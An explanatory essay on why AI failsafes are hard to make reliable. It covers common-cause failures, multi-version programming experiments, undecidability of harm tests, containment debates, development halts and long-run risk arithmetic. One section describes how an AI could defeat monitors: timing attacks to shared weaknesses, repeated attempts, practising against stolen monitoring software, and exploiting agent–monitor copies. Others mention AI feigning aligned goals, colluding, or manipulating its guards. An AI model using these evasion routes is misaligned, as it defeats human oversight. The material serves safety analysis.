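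Most failsafes can only lower the probability of harm, as lifeboats do, and small probabilities are hard to measure. If a shutdown system works in all of 300 realistic tests, testers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than one time in a million, they would need about three million tests without a failure. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, concludes that statistical methods can't establish the reliability of software on which lives depend. It also rejects a popular workaround, which is to combine several separately written programs and assume that they fail independently.

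### When one cause defeats several safeguards

Three layers of protection that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together 0.1% of the time if they are independent. Now suppose that in 5% of cases one cause, such as a power cut, defeats all three at once, while each layer still fails 10% of the time overall. Outside those cases, each layer fails about 5.3% of the time, so the chance that all three fail is:

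0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5%

If three layers each fail 10% of the time and share a weakness, all three might fail together about 5% of the time. That is 50 times the 0.1% chance for independent layers. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It is easy to miss, because testing each layer separately would show a 10% failure rate whether or not the layers shared a weakness. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would leave the chance that every layer fails at about 5%, whereas halving the chance of the shared cause would roughly halve it.

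Prevention, response and resilience can also fail together. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both prevention and recovery. For example, a cyberattack that paralysed a government could keep it from ordering a shutdown or distributing food.

Software engineers hoped to avoid shared mistakes by having separate people write the same program. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if they disagreed, which is safe unless both programs make the same mistake. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment on how often that might happen. The researchers asked 27 students at two American universities to write a program that reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor.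 They gave all the students the same specification and told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it through a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed about 700 times in the million tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two tests eight programs failed together.

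Many of the students made the same mistakes. For instance, the program had to recognise when three points lie on a straight line. This happens when the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student remembered only one of these cases. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Different training didn't prevent this, since the shared faults the researchers had analysed so far all involved programs from both universities.

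The published figures also show how much a majority vote would have helped. A single program would fail on about 700 tests in a million. If someone picked three of the 27 programs at random, at least two of them would fail together on about 37. If the programs failed independently, that would happen on only about one. Three programs were therefore roughly 19 times safer than one, but anyone who assumed independence would have expected them to be more than 600 times safer.

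Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs. Theirs were short, and most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

*Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) explains that language models have revived interest in the idea by making extra versions cheap to produce. But versions written by the same model could easily contain the same mistakes, so a company that has one model write three different monitoring programs may get much less protection than it would from three programs written independently.

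Dung and Mai compared seven AI alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as AI systems that pretend to share human goals or that collude with one another. The three techniques easiest to adopt have almost all the same weaknesses. These are training a model on human feedback, training it on another AI's feedback, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a system behaves well in training but generalises wrongly to new situations, which is a serious weakness in a defence against unanticipated dangers.

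Some combinations look more promising, such as debate with representation engineering. In a debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, who may catch a deceptive one. Representation engineering finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In Dung and Mai's analysis, the only weakness these two techniques clearly share is that a system may draw the wrong lessons from its training. However, nobody has shown that debate works in practice, and the analysis is exploratory and includes no measured failure rates.

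Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to one that fails less often. If an existing safeguard fails 10% of the time, adding one that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first also fails, lowers the overall failure rate to 5%. Adding one that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, lowers it to 2%. This is a good argument for safeguards outside the AI system, such as food stockpiles, because they don't depend on what a model learned in training.

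### An opponent looks for the shared weakness

If all three layers are disabled 5% of the time, an unrelated accident has about a 1 in 20 chance of happening while they are down. An AI system that wanted to defeat the layers could wait for such a moment or bring it about. Its chance of getting through might then be close to 100%, even though the safeguards are as reliable as before.

A system needn't know a failsafe's weakness in advance if it can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the system has a 64% chance of getting through at least once in 20 attempts. If defenders notice half of the failed attempts and shut the system down for good when they do, its chance of ever succeeding falls to about 10%. But a system that obtained a copy of the monitoring software could practise against it without anyone seeing the failures.

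Accident records are therefore weak evidence of how a failsafe would perform against a capable opponent. They show how often a shared weakness causes failures by chance, not whether an opponent could find one. Using copies of one model as both agent and monitor would make such a weakness easier to find, because whatever fooled the agent might also fool the monitor.

Defenders can search for shared weaknesses too. Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers study how several components could fail in the same way and change the designs to prevent it, rather than relying on chance to make their backup systems different. For AI failsafes, this means having testers attack all the safeguards at once, since testing each separately would miss the weaknesses they share.

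### Why no test works for every program

A perfect test for dangerous programs would remove the need to search for weaknesses, at least in the software. Developers could test each AI system before running it and reject any that would do harm. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, prove that no such test is possible. They rely on Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Their argument has four steps:

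1. Suppose there is a perfect harm test, which always says correctly whether a program will harm people.
2. Take any program, T, and write a new program that runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm only if T stops, so the harm test's verdict on it also reveals whether T stops.
4. Turing proved that nothing can reveal this for every program, so the perfect harm test can't exist.

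To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a system could run any program and that its input could be as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that total containment is impossible and that even the best possible test would still have a small error rate.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge objected in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers don't need a single test that works for every program. It pointed out that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers likewise prove things about particular programs, and they can write programs in ways that make this easier. An AI system can also be very capable without being able to run arbitrary programs.

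A test can also avoid the theorem by sometimes answering "don't know". If developers run only the programs that the test can prove harmless, they will run no harmful ones, provided that the definition of harm is right. They will also reject some harmless programs that the test couldn't settle, which might be acceptable for a powerful AI system. The harder problem is making a useful system simple enough to pass.

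In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) suggest starting with components that have a desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it, which yields an unlimited number of systems with the same property. Another method uses a filter that checks each of the model's outputs against a formal definition of acceptable behaviour and replaces anything unacceptable with a harmless default. The filter requires no understanding of the model, but the model has to finish its output before the filter can check it.

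Many AI models always finish running. A neural network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed amount of computation, so in principle someone could check it on every possible input. But even a 100-bit input, about 12 characters of text, has more than 10³⁰ possible values. At a billion per second, checking them all would take about 40 trillion years.

An AI agent is harder to check because it calls its model repeatedly and may never stop. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They stress that this makes it possible in principle to check whether the system is aligned, but doesn't ensure that it is. An agent that always stops after 1,000 steps could still release a pathogen on step 900.

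*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses related theorems to argue that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. But as the step counter shows, people can prove some things about a system without being able to predict everything it does. Even a filter that perfectly follows its definition of acceptable behaviour will still let through a danger that the definition's writers didn't think of.

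### Can anything hold against a superintelligence?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that no failsafe would hold against a superintelligence. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, an essay about the book, says that they consider disaster a predictable outcome rather than a speculative risk. They think the only rational response is an immediate and verifiable global halt to large-scale AI development, and that other policies are basically irrelevant.

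Someone can hold this view without knowing how the superintelligence would win. A chess beginner can't predict which moves a grandmaster will use to beat her, but she can predict that she will lose. Similarly, designers can't list every way around a failsafe. A superintelligence has to find only one, and if it succeeds, nobody can fix the mistake and try again.

The RAND researchers Michael Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater are more hopeful. They argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even a superintelligence is bound by the limits of computation and information theory. They concede that perfect containment may never exist, but safeguards based on physical and mathematical limits might block, delay or expose harmful actions. The goal is to make an attack harder and give defenders time to respond.

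Some of these limits are very strong. A computer can't run without electricity, however capable its software is. A secret 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so a machine that tried 10³⁰ of them every second would need more than 10³⁹ years to try them all. But this rules out only guessing the key. For most encryption in use, nobody has proved that there is no mathematical shortcut, so its security depends on an assumption that a better mathematician might disprove. An AI system could also steal the key or persuade someone to hand it over.

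*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* criticises RAND's approach on these grounds. It points out that human attackers have already defeated some of the recommended safeguards. The Stuxnet computer worm, for example, reached machines that had no connection to the internet. A metal enclosure that blocks radio signals does not stop an AI system from manipulating the person who can open the door. RAND also wants experts to re-evaluate the safeguards repeatedly and thoroughly, which could take years, and a fast-improving AI system might not leave them that much time.

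The two sides therefore make different assumptions about capability and warning time. Yudkowsky and Soares assume the system could find routes nobody has imagined, and that people won't be able to learn from a failure. Vermeer and Heitzenrater assume some barriers hold at any level of intelligence, and that people can install and test them before the system is strong enough to interfere. Gruetzemacher, who builds on their work, adds that many of these measures may have little effect unless countries adopt them widely.

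The two sides disagree less about perfect protection, since neither promises it. Suppose a failsafe would stop a superintelligence one time in ten. Someone certain that the system would otherwise destroy humanity would still put the risk of extinction at 90% and refuse to build it. Someone who started with an estimate of 1% would lower it to 0.9% and might go ahead. Both could agree that the failsafe helps, so proving this wouldn't settle whether to build the system.

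### Halting development as a safeguard

Halting the development of more powerful AI would be a general safeguard. Many pathways to existential catastrophe require such systems, so a halt would block all of those pathways, including those nobody has identified. It wouldn't block pathways that existing AI already makes possible. Companies could still hand decisions over to today's systems, and criminals could still misuse models that anyone can download.

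Enforcement is the most obvious difficulty. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) lists three obstacles to a ban: governments don't agree that AI threatens humanity's existence, AI is commercially attractive, and developers are in a race whose winner would take most of the benefits while everyone shares the risk. Deciding what to ban is also hard. A rule that allows current systems but forbids anything as capable as a human has a blurry boundary, while a ban on all machine learning would be clearer but would mean giving up far more.

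Governments could monitor the specialised chips that large models need, and limit how much computing power anyone may use for training. But such a limit becomes outdated as training methods improve. If the computing power needed to train a dangerous model halves every year, a developer will need only about a thousandth as much after ten years. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller projects, and lowering the limit to keep up would also restrict more harmless research.

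States could also try to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat isn't credible, because the United States and China couldn't carry it out without nuclear weapons. Relying on such threats to enforce a halt could also start a war, which the halt was meant to avoid.

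Even a successful halt has drawbacks. If advanced AI would have led to treatments that save a million lives a year, a ten-year halt would result in ten million deaths that those treatments would have prevented. If the halt also lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives on average and be worthwhile by this count. The figures for lives saved by treatments and for the reduction in extinction risk are both invented, and people who expect less danger or more benefit from AI will reach a different answer.

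A halt also leaves humanity exposed to other dangers for longer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) examines how the timing of superintelligent AI affects total existential risk, including risks from nature and other technologies. Suppose those other risks total 0.1% a year and advanced AI, if it went well, would end them. A 50-year delay would then add a risk of about 4.9%. If people used the time to lower the risk from AI from 10% to 4%, the total risk would be about 8.7%, so the delay would be worthwhile. If they lowered it only to 6%, the total would be about 10.6%, slightly worse than not waiting.

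The paper also discusses hardware overhang, in which chips keep improving during a halt and developers could make a sudden jump in AI capabilities once it ends. Failsafes handle sudden jumps worst, so a halt would have to cover chip production too, or end gradually.

Working for a halt may also compete with building failsafes for money and political attention. In the comments on *The Problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether improving humanity's odds in case there is only a three-year window is more valuable than trying to bring about a pause. The answer depends partly on how likely a pause is. Some preparations, such as monitoring chips and agreeing on procedures with other governments, would help with both.

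### Small risks over a long time

A halt or a failsafe that works this year also has to work next year, and for as long as the danger lasts. Cappelen and colleagues consider how humanity could survive AI for a few thousand years, and describe four "survival stories":

- **Technical plateau:** extremely powerful AI turns out to be too hard to build.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans it.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI has no goal that leads it to destroy humanity.
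- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that does have such a goal.

Emergency shutdown belongs to the last of the four stories, so it matters only if the other three have failed. Humanity perishes only if all four fail. Cappelen and colleagues calculate the chance of this by multiplying together the stories' chances of failing, each given that the earlier ones have failed. If each story has a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones have failed, humanity has a 6.25% chance of perishing. That chance falls to 0.01% if each story's chance of success is 90%, and rises to 66% if it is 10%. To get it below 1%, each story would need at least a 68% chance of success.

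These estimates are easy to get wrong if the stories have a common cause. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) argues that the relationships between the layers make doom more likely than a reader might first think. Suppose there is an even chance that governments will cooperate well, and that each story has an 80% chance of success if they do and a 20% chance if they don't. The average is still 50%, but the chance that all four fail is now about 21%. Multiplying the estimates is still valid if each one takes the earlier failures into account. The failure of one story is evidence that governments are cooperating badly, so the estimate for the next should be lower than 50%.

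Oversight has to be extremely reliable because small risks add up. If the risk of an existential catastrophe is r each year, and the years are independent, the total risk over n years is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

| Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

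Even a yearly risk of 0.1% makes a catastrophe more likely than not over 1,000 years. To keep the total risk over that period at 1%, the safeguards could allow a catastrophe only once in 100,000 years on average, and no test could confirm such a rate in advance.

The total risk is lower if the years aren't independent. Suppose the 0.1% yearly risk reflects doubt about the design, with a 10% chance that it has a flaw with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a 90% chance that it has no flaw. The risk over 1,000 years is then about 10% instead of 63%. The total risk is also much lower if safety keeps improving. If the yearly risk starts at 0.1% and halves every ten years, the total never exceeds about 2%.

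Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the risk would fall so steadily. They expect periods in which AI gains a new ability before anyone has a safeguard for it. Suppose the annual risk is 0.01% in 99 years of each century but 5% in the remaining year. Over 1,000 years, the total risk would be about 46%, most of it from the ten bad years. A safeguard that works well only in ordinary years would do little to lower this figure, so planners should focus particularly on periods when AI abilities are growing fast.

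A failsafe may not have to hold for 1,000 years. If people could replace today's AI with a much safer kind in 30 years, a yearly risk of 0.1% until then would add up to only about 3%. This assumes that developers wouldn't then use the extra safety to build more dangerous systems.
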